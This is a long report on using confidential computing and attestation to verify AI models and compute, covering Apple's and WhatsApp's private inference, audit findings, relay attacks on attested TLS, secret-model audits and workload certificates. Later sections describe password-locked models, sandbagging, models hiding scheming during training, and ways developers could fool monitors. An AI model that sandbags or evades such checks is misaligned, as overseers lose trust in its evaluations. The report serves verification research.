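*Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg) divides the attestation of a confidential virtual machine into levels. At the lowest useful level, a customer knows that the hardware is genuine but not what software it is running. Higher levels add the firmware, then the core of the operating system, and finally everything else. In the commercial AMD SEV-SNP clouds that the researchers examined, customers could only partly verify many of these levels. Often the cloud company provided no way to attest a component, or supplied a proprietary component whose source code customers could not read. Customers therefore still had to trust the cloud company, which confidential computing is supposed to make unnecessary.

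Developers who can't make a build reproducible sometimes use a trusted builder. Gloria Z gives the example of GitHub Actions, a service that can compile the code and sign a statement linking the source to the result. This is much easier, but the Verifier has to trust another company.

Neither Apple nor Meta fully connects source code to hashes. Apple publishes all its binaries but only some of its source code, so researchers have to work out the rest from machine code. Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds, but its auditors still described full reproducibility as challenging in April 2026.

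### Protection against targeting

Suppose an attacker has physically broken into one server and can read everything it processes, while the server still produces valid reports. If the service has thousands of servers, the attacker sees only a small random share of the requests. The damage is much greater if the attacker can steer a particular person's requests to that server.

Apple makes it harder to steer a particular user's requests to a compromised server by hiding the user's identity from whoever chooses the server. The relay hides the phone's address. The credential uses a blind signature, in which Apple signs a token without seeing it and so can't recognise it later. The load balancer therefore has no identifying information to use when it picks servers. To steer traffic by address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer. The phone also encrypts each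 request for only a few servers, so a compromised server cannot decrypt requests meant for others.

Meta uses the same approach, with a relay run by the company Fastly. Fastly also distributes the public keys that phones use for the relay and the credentials. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one user a unique key and recognise that user by it. Once a phone has been assigned a server, some WhatsApp features connect to it directly, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random server selection, a minimum number of candidate servers and strict limits on retries.

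Verifiers could also use anonymous routing to let inspectors connect as ordinary customers, so that the Prover can't treat them differently. Otherwise, a Prover that recognised an inspector could send the inspector to a compliant server and everybody else to a non-compliant one. This only works for services with many outside users, so it would not help with training runs or with models that a company uses only internally.

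### The audit of WhatsApp's design

Before launching the service, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) examines the design against a range of possible attackers. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems found in 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. They involved the anonymous credentials, the routing and attestation. A second firm, NCC Group (2025), worked mainly from the source code. Its report contains 21 further findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

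Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the problems, two of which came from an incomplete measurement.

The virtual machine loaded a file of settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. One possible setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load chosen code whenever a program starts. A malicious employee could have used it to run code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now rejects dangerous settings such as LD_PRELOAD and restricts the characters that settings can contain.

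The other gap was that the measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor supplies to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with permission to read and write protected memory, and the operating system would have given the device access. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

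The remaining two faults were in how phones checked the reports. Phones relied on the firmware version stated in a report, but an attacker who had broken an old version could make it report a newer version number. Phones now compare the stated version with the one in AMD's signed certificate. The reports also contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one virtual machine once could have saved its report and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from each connection.

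Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why.

Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes, but concludes that these faults were in the implementation, not in the basic idea of a TEE. That is encouraging for commercial services, because an audit can find such faults and engineers can fix them. Exploiting the two measurement gaps required control of the host machine, which at Meta would have taken a rogue employee or a successful intruder. But a Prover that owns its data centre already has that control, and it may not cooperate with a foreign auditor as Meta did with Trail of Bits.

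### A valid report from the wrong machine

In 2026, work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden exposed a weakness in how these services connect an attestation to a conversation. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS, which begins with a handshake, a short exchange of messages from which both computers derive secret keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which WhatsApp's version sends during the handshake.

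An attestation identifies software, but it does not show that the client has reached the intended machine. In a diversion attack, the attacker has compromised one machine that still produces valid attestations, and redirects a connection meant for an uncompromised server to it. The client sees the expected measurement and sends its data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes the problem to the protocol's focus on software integrity over server location.

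A relay attack uses a genuine report from a legitimate machine. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the machine uses in the handshake. The attacker can then pass the client's random number to that machine, collect a fresh report, and complete the handshake with the stolen key. The client accepts the report because everything in it matches, but it has agreed its encryption keys with the attacker, who can read whatever the client sends.

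Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of binding a report to a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Four of the methods put a single value in the report:

- the random number that a client sends in any TLS handshake
- a separate random number created for the attestation
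- a secret derived early in the handshake
- the server's public key

The other three combined these values. None of the seven prevented relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues argue that the report must include a secret shared by the two ends of that connection. The keys that protect the actual data depend on the whole handshake, so a report sent partway through cannot include them. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake.

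The public vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697 appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in confidential virtual machines, on AMD and Intel hardware. The record listed no known exploitation. Cocos AI's reply, *TLS and TEEs*, also named Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' product Contrast, and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

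The responses have varied. Edgeless Systems published two advisories over the summer and rated the second critical. The consortium's prototype was archived in July. Another vendor, Privasys, abandoned its vulnerable design in September and moved attestation to after the handshake. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for TLS, one draft standard was withdrawn by its authors. A newer draft adds a second attestation after the handshake but keeps the first. Sardar and colleagues accept that the second may stop relay attacks, but see no reason to keep the first. SC Media reports that the responsible IETF working group is making formal verification part of its work.

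In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta and Contrast as vulnerable. Meta's white paper, updated in October, covers an attacker who steals the private key, and relies on the random number to defend against this. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but it doesn't prevent a relay attack, in which the random number is fresh.

The danger to WhatsApp's users is probably modest. Meta's servers create a new key for each connection, so an attacker would have to steal it during the handshake, and anyone who can read keys inside a TEE may be able to read the messages there anyway. A Prover has more to gain, because with a key extracted from its own machine, it could let an approved server answer the Verifier's challenges while a different one did the work. Accepting only chips from an approved list, as Meta's log of authorised machines allows, would stop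 diversion to an unlisted machine but not a relay, since the report in a relay does come from an approved chip.

### Will commercial demand build what Verifiers need?

Apple, Meta and Google all now offer attested inference, in which users can check the software that runs the model before sending their data. Google announced its version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* (Clarke, 2025) describes it as a platform for the company's Gemini models. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil sell similar services.

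Gloria Z argues that governments should take advantage of this market. An auditor who checks a server does almost exactly what a customer's phone does, so a company could let a treaty inspector request attestations from all its deployments at little extra cost. The company could also add rules to the attested software, such as requiring every request to pass through a safety filter. Asking companies to add these checks to systems they have already paid for is much easier than asking them to build the systems from scratch.

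Apple's recent work supports this argument. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple does not control those buildings or make those chips, so it added protections that a Verifier would also want. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. It also requires the software attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest chip maker should not be enough to forge it. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that it was still running its own servers in parallel.

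Companies have little reason to defend against states. Gloria Z agrees that a company gains little from resisting the most extreme adversaries, and adds that tedious procedures tend to decay. Staff put off updates or ignore revoked keys, and Gloria Z would look for that kind of carelessness first as an attacker. Meta's threat model explicitly excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers. Apple does plan for skilled attackers with physical access. It photographs server components in high resolution at the factory, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the machines arrive. But Apple runs this process itself, so it is much less reassuring if the party under inspection is Apple or a government that can give Apple orders. Apple's second root of trust has a similar limit, because Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies.

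In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after surveying 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how companies run AI models. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. These are largely one researcher's judgements (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), though they fit the threat models the companies have published.

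The market for private AI services is likely to supply good software for checking attestations, along with logs, revocation lists and experienced auditors. It is much less likely to pay for chips that withstand attacks by their owner, because Apple's and WhatsApp's customers don't ask for them. Customers also don't need completeness, because a phone only has to check that one server will protect one request.

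## Attestable Audits: testing a secret model

A phone that connects to Apple's or WhatsApp's service can check which software will handle its request, but not whether the model has passed a safety test. If an auditor tests a secret model by sending questions to the developer's servers, the developer could read them and train its next model on the answers. The developer could give the auditor the weights instead, but then it may lose control of its product.

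*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the test on the model inside a TEE. Both go in encrypted, and only a signed score comes out. The developer is the Prover. The Verifier may be an auditor, a regulator, or a customer who wants to know whether the model answering a question is the one that passed the test.

### From encrypted model to signed score

The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test. The test consists of a program and a set of questions, and the developer sees neither. The audit then runs as follows.

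1. A TEE starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation that includes a fresh public key.
2. Once the developer has checked the attestation, it encrypts the model so that only this TEE can open it, and uploads it.
3. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops the test program and the model's code from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
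5. The test program outputs a single combined result. The TEE signs a certificate linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, posts it to a transparency log, and shuts down.

When a customer later uses the model, a new TEE gets the certificate from the log and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the model again, and the TEE stops if the model's hash has changed. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score could show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

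In the paper's text, the TEE signs the result together with the two hashes, but in the pseudocode for the audit, it signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. Whoever carries the TEE's traffic could therefore substitute a better score. Adding one field to the signed data would fix this, but an inspector who read only the text would not know the field was missing. The pseudocode also omits protection against replay attacks, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real system would need.

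### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on four processor cores in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is open and has 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of them written to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, Schnabl and colleagues also ran the compressed model outside the enclave, and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

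| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave itself slowed the model by only a tenth. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its own prices give that ratio for an ordinary CPU and about 48 for the enclave.

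Newer hardware has largely resolved the problems with speed and model size. In NVIDIA's benchmark of confidential GPUs, a model about fifty times as large as this one lost at most 7.5 per cent of its throughput.

Compression is a more lasting concern. Schnabl and colleagues include an optional step in which a TEE compresses a large model and certifies that the small version came from it. The developer can then have the small version tested and deploy the full one. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because it ran with different settings. A regulator who tests only the weaker version could miss dangerous abilities in the full model.

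### A trial with Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test a commercial Gemini model with questions that Google could not see (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to the technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (2026). The auditing organisation AVERI used private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

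According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, and PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. This was a big step up from a 2024 rehearsal, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, which used an open model as a stand-in for one of Anthropic's. MINT Research identifies the stand-in as GPT-2 and says that the test data had five rows. But Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been publicly available for more than a year, so the trial did not show that the method works for the largest models.

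AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, so outsiders learned that the method works but not how well the model performed.

Google was the Prover, and it also owned the cloud and was part of the root of trust. Its own services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce the operating system builds. This may be acceptable to an auditor who believes that Google would not forge results but might misuse the questions, whereas a Verifier who suspects the Prover of forgery should not accept it.

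Schnabl and colleagues' prototype similarly depends on Amazon. They suggest running the same audit separately on hardware from several makers, so that each Verifier can choose which signature to trust. This makes forgery harder but theft easier, because the model and the test are then in several TEEs, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both.

### Certificates for datasets and safety filters

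*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) extends the idea from test scores to other properties of confidential datasets, models and software. The owner uploads the item together with a public program that measures the property. The program runs without network access on a machine with a confidential GPU, and a controller in a separate TEE signs a certificate containing the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. Anyone can check the certificate later, even if the TEE no longer exists. The certificate also records an estimate of the energy used and the machine's approximate location, which nobody could reconstruct afterwards.

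In demonstrations on public material, Akkus and Rimac counted the licences in a collection of source code, compiled a Linux kernel, and ran a 65-minute benchmark on SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. Their largest language model was far smaller than the Llama model that Schnabl and colleagues used. CACTEE also assumes that the TEE is intact and excludes physical attacks.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to certify individual responses. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent receives and produces. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in the measured program and loads its private agent afterwards, so the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through the guardrail. The TEE then signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the response.

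In tests on Amazon's hardware, the guardrail and the agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without a TEE, and signing added a tenth of a second. The checks detected every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the report or the response.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless warn developers against advertising this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe items in their test. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can practise against a copy until harmful responses get through. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest loading the agent only as text that the machine cannot execute.

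In Jin and colleagues' experiment, Llama Guard and the agent's own model both ran on outside services, so the signed report showed that the program had called a filter but not which filter had replied. They leave it to each user to decide whether to trust those services.

### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

Unlike WhatsApp's log, the hash check in Attestable Audits ties the deployed model to a tested one. But it protects only customers who look at the attestation. The company could still run an untested model for everyone else, or a stronger one for its own staff. To detect either, a Verifier would need records that cover training and whole data centres.

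A developer might also have many versions tested and publish only the best result. MINT Research says that Meta tested 27 private variants of its models before it released Llama 4. The Attestable Audits protocol offers some protection, because the auditor has to encrypt its test for each new TEE. The auditor can therefore count the runs and ask about any that are missing from the log.

Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour either. A developer could train a model to fail questions about weapons unless the prompt contains a password, submit it for testing, and then add the password to the instructions that the deployed model receives with every request. The hash would still match because the weights would be the same. A Verifier could require the deployed software to use the same instructions as the test did, but a user who knew the password could still type it in.

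Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that has learned to recognise tests might sandbag even without instruction from its developer. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but does little to stop a model from sandbagging if it can tell it is being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute studied how to detect deliberate underperformance by setting two of its teams against each other. One team trained five models, some to underperform unless they received a password and others as decoys with odd but harmless habits. The other team tried ten methods of telling them apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that clever prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability. Further training did so consistently, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score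 after training did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

An audit in a TEE could use this method if the test program were allowed to retrain a temporary copy of the model. This would take more memory and time than asking the model questions, and the developer would have to agree to it. The regulator would get an estimate of what the model can do after retraining, which is probably more useful for assessing dangerous abilities than a record of how it answered.

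Testing only the finished model may also be a problem. According to MINT Research, the evaluation group Apollo Research expects that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version. A TEE could run the same tests on intermediate versions, but only if the developer supplied them.

### Checking a test that must stay secret

Everyone who relies on the score also has to trust a test they cannot read. The test may be badly designed, or its author may have built it to extract secrets from the model. Harack and colleagues call this the "who watches the watchers" problem of privacy-preserving evaluations.

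MLCommons states that a good result on its benchmark does not mean that a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It adds that experts wrote all the prompts, so they are not what real users type, and that results can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour. Signing the results does not remove these limits. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, which applies attestation to funding decisions, Bicakci (2026) likewise writes that attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed an application, but not that the decision was a good one.

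How much a malicious test could steal depends mainly on the format of the result. A count of correct answers out of 500 reveals at most about 9 bits per run. The compressed Llama model contains about 32 billion bits, so copying it this way would take more than three billion runs. But a few bits could still answer a sensitive question, such as whether a particular document was in the training data. If the test can return free text, the developer loses most of this protection. Attestable Audits specifies only that the test return a single combined result, so a developer would be wise to insist on a fixed numerical format before uploading anything.

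The main proposed safeguard is for both sides to review all the code before the TEE runs it. In Attestable Audits, only the regulator reviews the test. A company might accept this from its own government, but a state would be very unlikely to accept it from a rival state.

The Gemini trial tried a form of mutual review in which no code could run until both sides had approved it. But the code may contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals*, from MINT Research, explains the solution, in which each side breaks its code into small pieces and may hide some of them from the other. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden pieces use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An auditor can accept code without reading all of it because the hidden pieces cannot send the questions out.

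The trial did not fully achieve this. Rebuilding Gemini from openly available components was too much work, so some of Google's code remained closed to both inspection and the automatic check. AVERI knew this and went ahead. That seems reasonable for a first trial with a cooperative company, but a dishonest Prover would hide something in the code that nobody else could read.

Mutual review protects the two parties, but the public also needs a reason to believe that the secret questions are good. The test's author could publish a sample. MLCommons, for example, has released 1,200 prompts from a benchmark of more than 24,000, which lets outsiders judge their style and difficulty. But the author could choose a flattering sample. It would be more convincing if the author committed to the whole test first and somebody else then picked which questions to reveal.

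CACTEE also suggests running a public program over the secret questions to certify how many there are in each category, how many are duplicates, and how many already appear in published datasets. The program could not judge whether a question about biological weapons is sensible, which still requires an expert whom both sides trust. An auditor could also publish an old test once it had a replacement. Anyone could then check that the test's hash matched the earlier certificates and decide whether the scores were meaningful. MINT Research notes that MLCommons already keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them.

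When each side refuses to let the other read its code, they may need a jointly run facility for the test.

### How much assurance a signed score adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how far people can rely on an audit of a leading AI company. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, which later ran the Gemini test.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they may still miss |
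|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months through an API, and read some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Work for months with partial access to model internals, records and staff | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access | Tampered hardware or monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
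| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously, with attested hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A benchmark score from a TEE is mostly AAL-1 evidence, since it is based on a model's answers to an auditor's questions. The TEE makes this evidence more reliable because the auditor no longer has to trust the company about which model was tested. The hash check at deployment also meets one AAL-2 requirement, that auditors confirm the model in use is the one they audited. (Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures of a model's behaviour.) AAL-2 also includes interviewing staff, repeating some of the company's internal tests, and comparing its written policies with its actual decisions. Of these, a TEE could host only the repeated tests.

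Hardware attestation belongs to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues describe as "treaty-grade" and judged infeasible in January 2026. At that level, auditors would also destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering and pay rewards to whistleblowers. People may mistake a certificate from attested hardware for AAL-4 evidence even when the audit covered only AAL-1 questions.

Computing costs are unlikely to decide whether companies adopt the method. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, while even Schnabl and colleagues' slow prototype processed 100,000 tokens for less than $6. According to MINT Research, most of the expense in the Gemini trial was for legal agreements and code review. Much of that work might not need repeating when the developer updates its model, so rerunning the same test on each new version could be cheap. Brundage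 and colleagues want certificates to lapse after any material change to a system, and AI companies change their systems so often that a one-time audit would soon be out of date.

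## Signed workload records from every AI chip

A signed test score covers one model on one occasion. A Verifier who wants to know how a developer made that model, or what the rest of the data centre was doing at the time, needs records of far more work. Baker and colleagues propose that AI chips sign a record, called a workload certificate, for every job they run. If the scheme worked, it would cover three of the four subgoals by letting the Verifier confirm that declared work happened as described (1A), that it met the rules (1B), and that the known data centres did no other large-scale work (2A).

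### How a chip would keep records

The proposal depends on secure boot, in which a chip checks the signature on its system software (the firmware and operating system) at every start and runs the software only if the signature is approved. If secure boot is dependable, the chip can never have run unapproved system software, so as long as the approved software always writes a certificate, every job leaves one. Attestation is weaker in one respect, because it shows a Verifier only what a machine had loaded when it answered, not what it ran earlier.

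The chip's manufacturer normally approves the software. Baker and colleagues think a Verifier who distrusts the manufacturer might be able to take over that role by revoking the manufacturer's signing keys. Secure boot must also be at least tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who disables it leaves traces. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips. If a Prover had altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

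When the Prover loads a job, it states in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference (using a finished model), and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this statement with the code and with the data that actually pass through the chip. It can also log the data for the Verifier to test later inside a TEE. It then signs a certificate, and the hashes link one certificate to the next:

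| Job | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training code, dataset A | Model 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning code, dataset B, model 1 | Model 2 |
| Safety test | Test questions, model 2 | Score |
| Customer's request | Prompt, model 2 | Answer |

A Verifier could start from an answer given to a customer, find the hash of model 2, look up the model's test score, and follow the chain back to both datasets. The Verifier would need an explanation for any model whose hash appeared in no training certificate.

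### An early prototype

In 2024, the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released AICert, a simple version of the training certificate. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that publishing a model's code and data is not enough to confirm its origin, because repeating the training with the same code and data can produce different weights.

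Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes how AICert produces a certificate for a fine-tuned model. AICert rents a virtual machine in a commercial cloud and starts it from a standard software image. The machine records hashes of its software in the registers of a security component called a trusted platform module. AICert adds a hash of the training code and data, fine-tunes the model, and adds a hash of the new weights. The cloud provider then supplies a signed copy of all the registers, which becomes the certificate.

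AICert worked only for fine-tuning and only with public data, and no outsider had audited it. Its users also had to trust the cloud company completely. Its makers overstated what it could prove. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet writes that developers could use it to prove that they had not trained on copyrighted or biased data, but Mithril's own documentation says that a certificate shows only that particular code ran on particular data, and that somebody still has to check the contents. The documentation is right, because a hash can identify a dataset but doesn't reveal what is in it. A regulator looking for banned genetic sequences would still have to search the data.

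*AIBoMGen* (2026) continues this work with an open-source platform that observes training as a neutral third party and signs a list of the model's ingredients. The talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* describes another project, in which EQTY Lab worked with NVIDIA and Intel to produce certificates from TEEs in their chips.

### Code and data in disguise

A Prover can write code whose certificates are accurate but misleading. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, the Prover trains a model elsewhere, hides the finished weights in a dataset, and then runs a program that looks like training code but copies those weights into place. Every hash is correct because the chip did run that code on that data and produce that model, but the certificate doesn't show how the Prover trained the model.

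Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring training code to follow the standard form of gradient descent, the usual method of training:

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

Here W_i is the set of weights after i steps, X_i is a batch of training data, and f is the model's output on that batch. The loss L measures how wrong the output is. The gradient g_i describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the update rule u computes the change in the weights from the gradients so far.

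The Verifier runs each part in its own sandbox, so the update rule receives gradients but not the dataset. Limiting the update rule to, for example, 10,000 characters of code leaves no room for billions of hidden weights. The Verifier can also recalculate the gradients with its own program. The Prover could then hide a trick only in the code for f and L, so inspectors could focus there. These checks are heuristics, and a new kind of attack might get past them.

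Weights can also leave a cluster disguised as other data, such as the results of a weather simulation. The system software therefore can't rely on the output labelled "model" being the real one, and has to track data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues list this as a problem that still needs research.

Training data present similar difficulties. A Prover might rewrite biological sequences to look like ordinary text. A Verifier could compare word frequencies with those of normal text, measure how well an existing language model predicts the data, or ask the Prover to show where a random sample came from. But even data traced to a public dataset may contain a coded message that somebody planted there years before. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only datasets so old that a cheater would not have planned that far ahead, which would rule out recent material.

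A Prover could also declare the same job twice to hide that some chips were doing something else. Comparing hashes would catch only exact duplicates, so the Verifier would need to look for nearly identical jobs and limit how often they occur.

### Thousands of chips, some of them old

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips together. A Prover could mix a few chips that keep no records into a cluster of compliant ones to pass unlogged data or instructions to the rest. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check that its neighbours hold a certificate signed by the Verifier. Alternatively, the CPU in charge could list every chip on the job's certificate, so that an extra or missing chip would be noticeable. The chips could then encrypt their connections to stop anyone from swapping in another device. NVIDIA's encrypted links already protect traffic among eight GPUs in a server,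 but a training cluster is thousands of times larger.

The software that writes the certificates also has to be secure. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A system built only for verification could be much smaller. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who thought one of these would be good enough even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

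Older chips are harder to deal with, because a software update cannot add a security feature that the silicon lacks. New features also spread slowly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip governance features, and that these would take another four years to become widespread. Ansari rates workload attestation in TEEs as still needing research before governments could rely on it. (Part of the reason was that confidential mode could not cover several GPUs, which is no longer true within a server.)

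In the meantime, a Verifier could monitor older chips from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a blunter fallback, in which the owner switches off any hardware that nobody can verify and the Verifier keeps checking that it stays off.

### The missing one per cent

Even if every certificate is accurate, the Verifier still needs to know whether any are missing, because an operator can run an unmonitored virtual machine beside an attested one. In Gloria Z's example, the Prover hides 1 per cent of the computing done by 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. The hidden share is 10^17 operations per second, so reaching 10^24 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for training, it would take about 290 days.

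The treaty's compute limit matters even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft agreements whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The same 100 hidden GPUs would need more than 300 years to reach the upper limit. But a company with a million GPUs could hide 10,000 in the same 1 per cent and reach 10^27 in a little over three years. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so 100 hidden GPUs would be too few for it to cover. A treaty with a limit of 10^24 would need much more exact accounting than they set out to provide.

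Secure boot could help here if the approved system software included the hypervisor, because the hypervisor has to keep track of every virtual machine it starts. It could record that a second machine ran, and for how long, without access to its contents. To stop the Prover from withholding the record, each chip could store a count of its certificates that can only increase, for example by burning tiny fuses. If a chip reported 412 certificates and the Prover had handed over 411, the Verifier would know that one was missing. All of this fails if the Prover has defeated secure boot, so a Verifier would also want evidence from outside the chip.

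### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means comparing the work that a Prover declares with the work its chips could have done. One method uses chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it, so the Verifier has to estimate it. Suppose the Verifier assumes 40 per cent but the Prover's engineers secretly achieve 45 per cent. The declared work then takes only 40/45 of the expected time, which leaves 11 per cent of the chip-hours free for undeclared work. To limit that to 1 per cent, the Verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about 0.4 percentage points.

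The Verifier could assume high utilisation to be safe, but an honest company with less efficient software could then not account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help such a company improve its software, but acknowledge that this would transfer technology, which governments may not want to give to a rival.

The Verifier can also use electricity meters to estimate the number of operations, by multiplying the energy used by the chip's efficiency, meaning the operations it performs per unit of energy. Efficiency depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the wear on the chip. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is at least as large as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. A longer measurement averages out such fluctuations, but it cannot correct an efficiency estimate that is consistently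 too high or too low.

Patterns in power use and network traffic can also show what kind of work a cluster is doing. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it on operators who were trying to disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier of this sort could not tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one. A network meter measures how much data moves, and a small job that stays inside one server might barely affect the reading. (Network taps, which record the data themselves, would reveal more.)

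AI chips also have their own counters, which on an H100 already track operations, memory accesses and traffic. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheater, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can access them. They are also a risk to the Prover, since the CounterSEVeillance attack uses similar counters to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines.

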